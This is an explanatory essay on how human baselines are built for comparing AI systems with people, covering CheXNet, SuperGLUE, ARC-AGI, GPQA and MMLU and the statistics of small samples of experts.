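# Comparing AI with people when the top of human ability is poorly measured

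## What a human baseline is and what a small sample can miss

A human baseline is a group of people's measured or estimated score on a task, used as a reference for an AI system's score on the same task. Most claims that an AI has reached "human level" or become "superhuman" rest on such a baseline. The choice of comparison group, meaning the people the baseline represents, strongly influences the conclusion. The same AI score can look excellent next to that of crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small sums through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and mediocre next to that of specialists. Researchers disagree about which comparison to use. Some would compare AI with typical adults, others with qualified professionals or the best living performers, and some would drop comparison groups and place people and machines on one shared scale.

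The few best performers at a task make up the upper tail of the distribution of human ability. Because they are rare and evaluators seldom test them, we may not know how good the best humans are when someone claims that a machine has surpassed them.

### CheXNet and the four radiologists

CheXNet, a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, is an early case. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained the network on nearly 99,000 X-rays from a public collection and then had four practising radiologists at Stanford University label 420 others. The radiologists had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one had specialist training in chest radiology. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of X-rays flagged as pneumonia that really show it) with recall (the share of real pneumonias that the reader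 flags). CheXNet scored 0.435, and the radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. The program did better than three of the four, and the paper's abstract describes its performance as "a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

Whether that made CheXNet superhuman depends partly on what the word means, but the design of the comparison matters too. Rajpurkar and colleagues had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. They graded CheXNet against each radiologist's labels in turn and averaged the results, and they graded each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The scores therefore measured agreement with the other readers. A radiologist who correctly spotted a pneumonia that everyone else had missed would have scored lower for it, so the test was a poor way to find out whether any of the four was among the best in the profession.

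The paper reports that CheXNet's lead over the average radiologist, 0.051, was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084. To get the interval, the researchers drew new sets of images from the 420, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores 10,000 times, keeping the same four radiologists throughout. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of X-rays but not in the choice of radiologists. It supports the claim that CheXNet agreed with the other readers better than these four radiologists did on average, which is much narrower than a claim about radiologists in general. One radiologist scored higher than CheXNet, but their intervals (0.390 to 0.492 for the radiologist and 0.387 to 0.481 for CheXNet) overlap almost entirely, so it is unclear which is better. The radiologists also had neither the patient's history nor the side view of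 the chest, which is needed for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

The LessWrong essay *superhuman isn't well specified* uses CheXNet, a program that reads X-rays, as an example of a case where it is unclear whether a machine is superhuman. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so a program that reads X-rays about as well as a radiologist is better at it than 99% of people. It is also better than about three quarters of radiologists, if a sample of four is representative. The essay then describes a hypothetical radiologist who is still slightly better than the program, and raises the question of whether the program would become superhuman when that person retires.

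A claim that a machine has surpassed people is much clearer when it specifies which people. The weakest version is "better than the average person". For a specialised skill this is a low standard, which any junior radiologist meets. Rajpurkar and colleagues set out to show that CheXNet was "better than the average expert". A much stronger claim is "better than any person", and chess is the standard example. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, the LessWrong essay puts the average serious player at about 1500, the best human at 2837 and the best programs at 3700. Taken at face value, a gap of 863 points means that the best human would expect to score less than 1% of the points in a long match. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an estimated rating of only about 2850. It was roughly level with the best people,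 and chess programs became clearly superhuman only later.

The strongest claim is that an AI is better than all people together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, describes it as performing intellectual feats beyond any human or collection of humans. Testing people one at a time cannot establish a claim like this, however many take part, because organisations divide up work, check it and continue it for years.

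A human baseline can be stated more precisely as a percentile, the percentage of a comparison group that scores below a given mark. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates a scale of AI levels that Morris and colleagues defined by percentile. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. Its examples include Deep Blue as a Virtuoso and the modern chess program Stockfish as Superhuman. The step from Virtuoso to Superhuman is larger than it looks, because in a profession of 50,000 people, 500 are still above the 99th percentile, and "100% of humans" includes people whom no evaluator has tested.

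All four meanings also assume that people and machines can be ranked from worst to best. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a chess computer that defeats a world champion but loses to an amateur, and doubts that one could simply call it good at chess. According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay, something similar has happened in Go, where odd tactics that would fail against a human reliably work against the best programs. Cost also complicates the comparison. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average crowdworker gets about 64%, but it tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at around $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Whether that counts as beating people depends on what one wants to know.

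### What the best of a few people can tell

Suppose that ability at some task follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that an evaluator tests n people picked at random. The best score among them, called the sample maximum, is a very poor estimate of the human limit when n is small. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a technical note on gwern.net, compares several ways to compute the average sample maximum. For five people, it is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a normal population lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) For 100 people it is 2.5, and the note's formulas give about 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million.

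If ability follows a normal curve and is scored on the scale that IQ tests use, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of five random people would average about 117, the best of a hundred about 138 and the best of a million about 173. The best of five would therefore be, on average, 3.7 standard deviations below the best in a city of a million. Testing more people closes this gap slowly, since each further increase of the same size takes many more people than the last. If performance is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are far more common than a normal curve predicts, the best people are even further above average.

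One can also ask what share of the population would still beat the AI, and for this the shape of the curve does not matter. Say that the AI has outscored all n people in the sample. If a share p of the population would beat it, then a person picked at random fails to beat it with probability 1 − p, and all n people fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean sweep becomes. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the probability of a clean sweep has dropped to 5%, which works out as

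p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for early drug trials in which none of a handful of patients has had a particular side effect. They warn researchers not to infer from such a result that the treatment is harmless. A person who fails to beat the machine counts the same in the formula as a patient who doesn't have the side effect, so a small sample in which nobody beats the machine doesn't show that nobody can.

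| People tested (n) | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of the population that may still beat an AI that beat all n (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 22% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 300 | 2.9 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.0003% |

An AI that beats four out of four randomly chosen experts may still be worse than the typical expert. When an AI beats everyone in a larger sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of experts who are better than it is close to 3 divided by the sample size. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one expert in a hundred is better, an evaluator needs the AI to beat all 299 experts in a sample of 299. For one in a thousand, the sample has to be about 3,000, and in a profession of 50,000 people that would still leave room for 50 who are better. A random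 sample of practical size can support the claim that an AI is better than the average expert, but random sampling is close to hopeless for showing that it is better than any person, which requires deliberately seeking out the best people.

CheXNet lost to one of the four radiologists. For that result, the same binomial method gives a lower bound of about 1% and an upper bound of about 75% on the share of radiologists who could beat it. A sample of four is therefore too small to show whether hardly any radiologists could beat the program or most could.

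These calculations assume that the evaluator picks people at random from the comparison group and that each score shows exactly how good the person is. Real baselines meet neither assumption. Baseliners, the people recruited to do the tasks, are mostly volunteers or hired workers who were easy to reach. CheXNet's four all came from one university. If the best specialists never answer such invitations, a larger n will not bring them in, and the formula bounds the share of better performers only among the kind of people who do answer. Close colleagues may also share training and habits, in which case four of them provide less information than four strangers would. Recruitment can also make a sample much better than a random one. If an evaluator recruits twelve champions and a machine beats them all, the result is much stronger evidence of the machine's ability than the 22% in the table implies.

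Chance also affects test scores. Someone who would get 90% of questions right in the long run will typically score about three points above or below that on a test of 100 questions, so a person who is better than the AI may still score lower. The top scorer in a group has usually had some good luck, so the sample maximum slightly overstates that person's ability, and it remains a poor guide to the best person in the population. A test that is too easy hides differences in ability altogether. Burden points out that two test-takers who both score 99% need not be equally capable.

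### How evaluators have built their baselines

Evaluators often depart from the textbook sample in several ways at once. Language benchmarks from a few years ago are good examples because their makers described at least some of what they did. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The leading systems at the time had passed the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and people were beginning to call such tasks solved.

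On almost all of the ten tasks, the systems answered the full set of questions while people answered only a sample, in some cases just 100 questions. On BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the set. They scored 89.0, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. But a score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance in which questions people were given.

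It is also unclear which people SuperGLUE's human baseline represents. For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE gave crowdworkers a short training round and admitted to the main round only those who did at least as well as the median worker. It then took the majority vote of five workers on each question. The score therefore reflects the combined answers of a group from the better half of the applicants, and represents neither the average person nor the best one. For another task, WiC, SuperGLUE averaged individual scores instead, so "human" has different meanings even within one benchmark.

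Crowdworkers earned $23.75 an hour on the six tasks but $3.60 on a reading task called ReCoRD. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low wage helps explain why machines beat people so clearly on ReCoRD. Selection and voting raise a baseline and poor pay probably lowers it, but the published number alone does not show which effect was larger. The papers often did not even report the number of annotators or their background.

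Comparison groups are often small in medicine too, though they consist of trained specialists. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared deep-learning programs with doctors on medical images. The median study had four experts in its comparison group, the same number as CheXNet's. The middle half of the studies had between two and nine, and only 14 of the 81 reported calculating the sample size they needed. Even if the program had beaten every expert in a median study, the upper bound in the table would be 53%, and with nine experts it would be 28%. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Of these, 23 called it superior, and none of those 23 said that further prospective trials were needed.

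More than half of the studies included non-experts in the human comparison group. Nagendran and colleagues note that this can lower the human average and make the AI look better by comparison, although 41 of those 45 studies gave separate figures for the experts. The review also includes an example of how much the test setting matters, apart from the number of doctors. A program for diagnosing cataracts in children had reached 98% accuracy in an earlier, non-randomised test. In a randomised trial with 350 patients at Chinese eye clinics, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

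Comparison groups may have grown since then, though the evidence is thin. A more recent review of cancer models, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, reported an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. A few large studies can raise an average well above the typical case, so this figure is hard to compare with a median of four. Even if a model beat all 12 of 12 randomly chosen clinicians, the upper bound on the share of clinicians it does not beat would still be 22%.

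Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest audit of human baselines for large general-purpose models, in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, based partly on measurement theory, the branch of statistics and social science concerned with whether a test measures what it should. They applied the checklist to 115 baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm statements about how people and AI differ.

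Poor documentation is easier to fix than a small sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, where comparisons with experts may help determine whether a model is safe to release. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also describe the conditions and resources these people worked with, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point.

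*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three contained several of the recommended details, but many other details appeared inconsistently, and a few were in none of the reports. A reader who does not know how many people took a test, or where they came from, cannot use the arithmetic above to work out even the crude upper bound on how many others would have beaten the machine.

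## The case for comparing AI with typical adults

Ordinary adults can follow a conversation, learn the rules of a new game, remember an errand and notice when a plan is going wrong. A machine that cannot do one of these things lacks something most people have, however well it does in a medical exam. This is the main reason to compare AI with typical adults when the claim concerns human intelligence in general. Typical adults are also a practical choice because they are plentiful, so an evaluator can test hundreds or thousands of them and find out fairly precisely where an AI's score falls. Random sampling works well for this, though it is close to hopeless for finding the best people at a task.

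### Ten faculties and a percentile for each

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn the idea into a procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They wanted to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. The team hypothesizes that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

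An evaluator would give the AI tests of each faculty that had never been public, so that it could not have seen the answers in training. A large sample of people would take the same tests with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Tools matter because an AI that looks up a historical date online is showing that it can search, not that it can remember. The evaluator would then calculate the percentage of people the AI outscored on each faculty, producing a profile of ten percentiles.

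The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high school degree. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to capture the range of human ability. They limit it to adults with this much schooling because they also care about performance in real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling and fully develop only as adults. Google DeepMind's earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues, whose top level is "Superhuman", used skilled adults instead. The new group is easier to define, because the skilled adults are different for every task and researchers can disagree about who they are.

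This is still a proposal. The paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the team considers existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Scoring above the median on every faculty is also harder than scoring above the median on average. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but it would still be only one in eleven if scores followed normal curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. A system that just clears the median on every faculty is therefore more evenly capable than most people, although most people would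 beat it on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as able to match almost anyone in the sample. But 1% of the sample would still beat it on any one faculty. If a different 1% beat it on each faculty, 10% of the sample would beat it on at least one.

Requiring the AI to match the sample maximum on every faculty would be a stronger test than using the 99th percentile, but Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen adults take a test. The tenth-best score is roughly the 99th percentile, and there is a 95% chance that between 0.5% and 1.7% of the whole population would beat it. For the best score, the range is from 0.003% to 0.4%, or about 2,500 to 370,000 people in a population of 100 million adults. The absence of a single brilliant participant can change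 the maximum a great deal but would hardly move the 99th percentile.

Even a result at the 99th percentile is weak evidence about the limits of human ability. Burnell and colleagues write that any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human capabilities, and that such a result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They also want evaluators to report the uncertainty from poorly written tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended faculty, and AI systems that give different answers to the same question.

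### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

The ARC-AGI benchmarks apply a similar idea to one kind of ability, and they have results from both people and AI systems. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no language or specialist knowledge. François Chollet introduced them in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now develops them.

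The foundation chose puzzles that are relatively easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) contrasts this with other benchmarks, which test "PhD++" skills, and argues that easy puzzles expose missing abilities that do not emerge just from making models larger. It defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Under that definition, one puzzle that most people can solve and an AI cannot is enough to refute a claim that the AI has general human-level ability. Success on the existing puzzles is much weaker evidence for the claim, because someone may later find another such puzzle.

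The well-known human score of 100% on the benchmarks is a union score, the share of tasks that at least one member of a group solved, so it doesn't measure how well a typical person does. For the original private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it came from two people who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every puzzle. *H-ARC* (2024) describes a broader test of people recruited online, with about ten attempting each public puzzle. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one participant solved it. This is good evidence that the puzzles don't require an AI researcher or an academic. The average participant, however, got about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

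ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, had a larger human study. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people attended supervised 90-minute sessions and were paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. A puzzle was eligible for the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid. The "100%" means that every puzzle in the evaluation sets passed this screening, and it could hardly have been lower because the designers removed the puzzles that failed.

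The study was not designed to give anyone a complete individual score. Participants tried an average of about 33 of the 1,848 test grids, and there is no record of anyone solving all 120 puzzles in the set that ARC Prize uses to compare AI systems. The average participant scored 60%. Some of the puzzles may also be hard for most people, because the standard required only two solvers out of ten. If 20% of adults can solve a puzzle, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten random testers will solve it. If only 10% can, the chance is still 26%.

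Both human figures are useful, but they measure different things. An AI that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 has clearly beaten the average participant but failed some puzzles that at least a few ordinary people can solve. No individual is known to have scored 100%, so that figure does not show that the AI is below "human level". A fair comparison with the panel would use a group of ten different AI systems and give credit for every puzzle that at least two of them solved.

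The participants were people who signed up for a paid session and attended, mostly at one venue in San Diego, so they were not the representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between participants' performance and their occupation, mathematical background, programming skill or experience with puzzles. That is somewhat reassuring, but participants reported their own backgrounds, and their accuracy varied considerably for reasons the survey did not capture.

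### Which human does ARC-AGI-3 use?

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, each with several levels. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and have to work out the goal and the rules by trial and error, without instructions. About ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

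An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level it finishes, the AI earns (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI took, up to a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the AI earns nothing for levels it doesn't finish.

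The value of h depends on which human the benchmark uses. At first it was the second-best player on each level, but in April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. In at least one game, a player had to make an early choice without being able to tell which option was shorter, so a lucky guess by one of the best players could set a baseline that good reasoning alone would not reliably reach.

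ARC Prize calculates the median for each level using only the players who completed it. If their number is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. In a game called bp35, only 2 of 14 people reached the end, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level. On hard levels, the "median human" is therefore well above the typical participant. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the private games that decide official scores are harder.

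OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% by these rules. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its own models were doing badly at the time. But 48% is plausible, because more than half of all attempts on the public games ended before the last level.

AI systems went from failure to near-perfect scores on these games in about six months. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best system scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries its notes from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With this second harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels,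 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the latest scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, has the highest scores on both newer benchmarks.

| Benchmark | People as a group | Average participant | Best AI score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.8% of public puzzles solved by at least one of about ten people | 64% | 98.5% |
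| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% of puzzles at least partly solved by at least two of about nine or ten | 60% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% of games finished by at least two of about ten | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | 100% |

The human and AI figures in a row do not always come from the same puzzles, and the 100% for GPT-6.2 probably reflects the more favourable harness, since GPT-6 scores 99.95% in the same table. But the gaps between the AI scores and the average participant's are far too large for these details to explain, so the best AI systems are better than typical adults on these tasks.

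The ARC-AGI-3 score is a poor way to judge whether AI systems are better than the best adults, which is a separate question from whether they match typical ones. A score of 100% means performance at about the level of the median finisher or better. The score is capped there, so an AI slightly better than that person and one far better than anyone alive can get the same result. ARC Prize does not treat these scores as proof of AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and it is already planning harder benchmarks. This position is consistent with the view that typical adults are the right comparison group, but it also shows that a single success establishes little under that view.

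### Crowdworkers as a cheap substitute

A representative sample of adults is expensive, so for years language researchers used crowdworkers instead. In an early example from 2019, Nangia and Bowman trained non-experts on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that came before SuperGLUE. The non-experts averaged 87.1, and AI systems soon passed them. Declerck and colleagues report that by 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard, 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on the second version of SQuAD.

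SuperGLUE's human baseline is a poor estimate of what typical adults can do because of its partial tests, uneven pay and mixed scoring rules, so these rankings are weak evidence that machines have overtaken typical adults. A large number of crowdworkers does not fix these faults. ReCoRD, the worst-paid task, had 2,257, far more than most baselines. If low pay made them hurry, testing another 2,000 on the same terms would only have given a more precise estimate of how people perform when they hurry.

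SQuAD's human baselines had a different weakness. People read a passage and marked the shortest stretch of text that answered a question. In the first version, the researchers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one person's answer as the human attempt and used the others as the key. The strictest measure requires an exact match, so someone who marked "in 1925" where the others had marked "1925" would lose the point despite understanding the passage. Declerck and colleagues think this procedure probably underestimated people. On exact match, the best systems were 8.3 points ahead of people in the first version and 4.1 points ahead in the second, for which the researchers chose the human answer by majority vote. The second version also had unanswerable questions, so the smaller gap cannot be attributed to majority voting alone.

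Some answer keys were wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. Declerck and colleagues gave 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen six questions from WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On three of the six, most participants disagreed with the key. For example, only 7 agreed with the key that "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". Six questions are too few to show how common such cases are, but they show that a person can lose points without misunderstanding anything.

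### How a gap of 7.8 points can arise

MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, had one of the largest gaps between people and machines. The test-taker reads a paragraph and a question, then marks each of several candidate answers true or false. Any number may be true. People scored 81.8, and the best system, ST-MoE-32B, scored 89.6.

Two common explanations for such a gap do not apply here. Four native speakers marked all 166 test items, as the systems did, so the people did not get harder questions by chance. The human score also came from a majority vote, which usually raises a baseline.

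The score is F1, which the CheXNet study also used. A hit is an answer that both the test-taker and the key mark as true, a false alarm is one that only the test-taker marks as true, and a miss is one that only the key marks as true. If false alarms and misses are equally common, F1 is hits divided by hits plus misses. A score of 81.8 then means two misses and two false alarms for every nine hits (9/11 is 0.818), and a score of 89.6 means about one of each (9/10 is 0.9). The system's lead is therefore roughly one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm for every nine hits.

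Careless work by the four readers could explain much of this. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have contributed, though MultiRC's creators did not report what they paid. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. One paragraph reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81, and the question asks how old he was. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true, but "81" and "80" as false. A perfect reader, who marks both versions of 81 as true and both versions of 80 as false, gets one hit, one false alarm and one miss, for an F1 score of 50. Another question asks what changes the motion of a moving object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false.

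A small number of such errors could produce the whole gap. If about one in thirteen of the answers that the key marks as true were false, and the same number of true answers were marked as false, a perfect reader would lose 7.8 points. Declerck and colleagues give examples of bad keys but no error rate for MultiRC, so the actual loss is unknown.

Errors in the answer key should lower AI systems' scores too, unless the systems have learned to reproduce those errors. The systems at the top of the SuperGLUE table had trained on examples from the same tasks, and there is evidence that such systems pick up the habits of the people who wrote the questions. On several datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because a single word such as "not" often indicated the answer. Nangia and Bowman also compared people and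 systems on only the GLUE questions on which all five human annotators agreed. The gap widened by more than three points on average. On some tasks the systems scored lower on these clear questions than on the full test, which is hard to explain unless some of their success came from reproducing doubtful answers.

The evidence from Declerck and colleagues supports the claim that a machine can beat a group of crowdworkers by 7.8 points without reading better than a careful, ordinary adult. They acknowledge that, without a fair test, they cannot claim the opposite of what the leaderboards suggested, that people read better than the systems of 2023.

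### Typical adults and specialised work

A better sample would fix the faults of crowdworker baselines, but a typical adult still could not interpret a chest X-ray, draft a merger agreement or design a bridge. An AI could therefore match typical adults on every test and still be useless in most skilled jobs. A company or government that took "human-level" to mean "able to do the work" would be badly misled.

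Defenders of the typical-adult standard can accept all of this, because a claim about human cognition in general is not a claim about radiologists. Someone who has never studied medicine still has a fully human mind, including whatever AI researchers hope to match. Burnell and colleagues state that their tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

This reply works better for some faculties than for others. Every adult uses attention and planning daily, so a percentile among adults is informative for these faculties. But Burnell and colleagues' definition of memory also covers specialist knowledge of medicine, law and finance. Most adults know little about these fields, so an AI could outscore nearly all of them on medical questions while knowing much less than a doctor. A representative sample does not solve this problem, because if one adult in 10,000 belongs to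 some profession, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 90% chance of containing nobody from it.

Comparing how well people and machines learn, instead of what they already know, might avoid the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation does this in *ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A typical adult is not a surgeon, but some adults became surgeons by learning. But "any skill a human can" acquire includes skills that only a few people ever master, so the definition, taken literally, requires much more than a typical adult can do. The tests also cover only the first steps of learning. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study had at most 30 minutes with each game, whereas a surgeon trains for years.

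## The case for comparing AI with qualified professionals

A hospital considering an AI to read scans would otherwise hire a radiologist, so it needs to know whether the AI does the work as well as a radiologist would. On this view, AI should be compared with people qualified for the task, as judged by the usual marks of qualification, such as a degree, a licence or years in the job. These marks are imperfect guides to skill, but employers already rely on them and evaluators can check them.

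AI developers have increasingly adopted this view. OpenAI describes a progression from exam-style questions, through software engineering and machine learning tasks, to tasks taken from the work of experienced professionals. METR, which tests AI systems, also recruits experienced programmers to do software tasks. But developers and journalists quote "expert" scores that were produced in very different ways, and one of the best-known scores was not measured at all.

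### Two expert scores for the same questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. It comes from a larger collection that Rein, Hou and colleagues described in *GPQA* (2023). They hired people who had or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write questions that a clever outsider could not answer even with a search engine. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, and the writer could revise it after feedback from the first. Three skilled non-experts, who had similar training in a different field, also tried each question and could search the web for as long as they liked.

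The experts who checked the Diamond questions for Rein and colleagues scored about 81% on them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that experts with PhDs it had recruited scored about 70%. o1 scored about 78%, above the experts OpenAI recruited but below those who checked the questions.

Much of the difference probably comes from how Rein and colleagues chose the 198 questions. A question normally qualified only if both experts answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. They made an exception if one expert got it wrong but then recognised the mistake or followed the writer's explanation. The 81% comes from the same answers they used to choose the questions.

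| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who checked the questions | All 546 in the collection | about 65% |
| The same group of experts | The 198 Diamond questions | about 81% |
| Experts whom OpenAI recruited later | The 198 Diamond questions | about 70% |
| Skilled non-experts | All 546 in the collection | about 34% |
| The same group of non-experts | The 198 Diamond questions | about 22% |

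Without the exception, the experts would have scored 100% on the Diamond questions regardless of ability, because every question that one of them missed would have been excluded. The exception kept some of those questions in the set. This filtering doesn't help a new expert, because nobody removes the questions that person misses.

The same selection lowers the non-experts' score. Suppose all the questions were equally hard and each non-expert had a 34% chance of answering any of them correctly. At most one of the three would then be right on 73% of the questions, and their average score on those questions would be 20%. That is close to the reported 22%, but in this example the score falls only because the selection favors questions on which the non-experts were unlucky. On new questions of the same difficulty, they would average about 34% again.

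This also explains how people with scientific training and a search engine could score below the 25% expected from random guessing. By the same calculation, three people guessing at random would average about 17% on the questions that were kept. Some of the wrong answers may have been tempting, but the score isn't evidence of that.

Real questions vary in difficulty, and the selection also removed some that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. That should help any competent expert, so part of the rise from 65% to 81% is genuine. If OpenAI's experts were as able as the original ones, their score suggests that about 5 of the 16 points reflect better questions and the other 11 reflect selection. This estimate is rough because OpenAI did not report in its announcement how many experts took part, how it matched them to questions or how much time they had.

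The 70% figure is therefore better for predicting how a newly hired scientist would do, even though it is thinly documented. The 81% figure is the original experts' accuracy on questions that were kept largely because those experts had answered them correctly.

Both figures combine the scores of specialists who each worked only in their own field, with physicists answering the physics questions and chemists the chemistry questions. A chemist who took the whole test would be a non-expert for much of it and would probably score well below 70%. The combined score is a reasonable baseline if an employer would send each question to the right specialist, but it is misleading if readers take the 70% to be what one person with a PhD can do.

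The choice between 70% and 81% mattered a great deal for o1 but matters little for current models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports scores of 96.0% for that model, 94.6% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. All three are far above both expert figures, so they answer these questions better than the typical specialist does. These figures don't show how the models compare with the best specialists, because neither group of experts was chosen to include the best.

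### An expert score that nobody measured

MMLU, a test that for several years appeared in almost every announcement of a new language model, has an even less direct expert baseline. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for real exams.

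Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Each question has four options, so guessing would earn 25%. The crowdworkers did about as well as someone who knows one answer in eight and guesses the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. For subjects based on a real exam, they used the 95th-percentile score where they could find it, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. Otherwise, they made what they call "an educated guess". They then combined the results.

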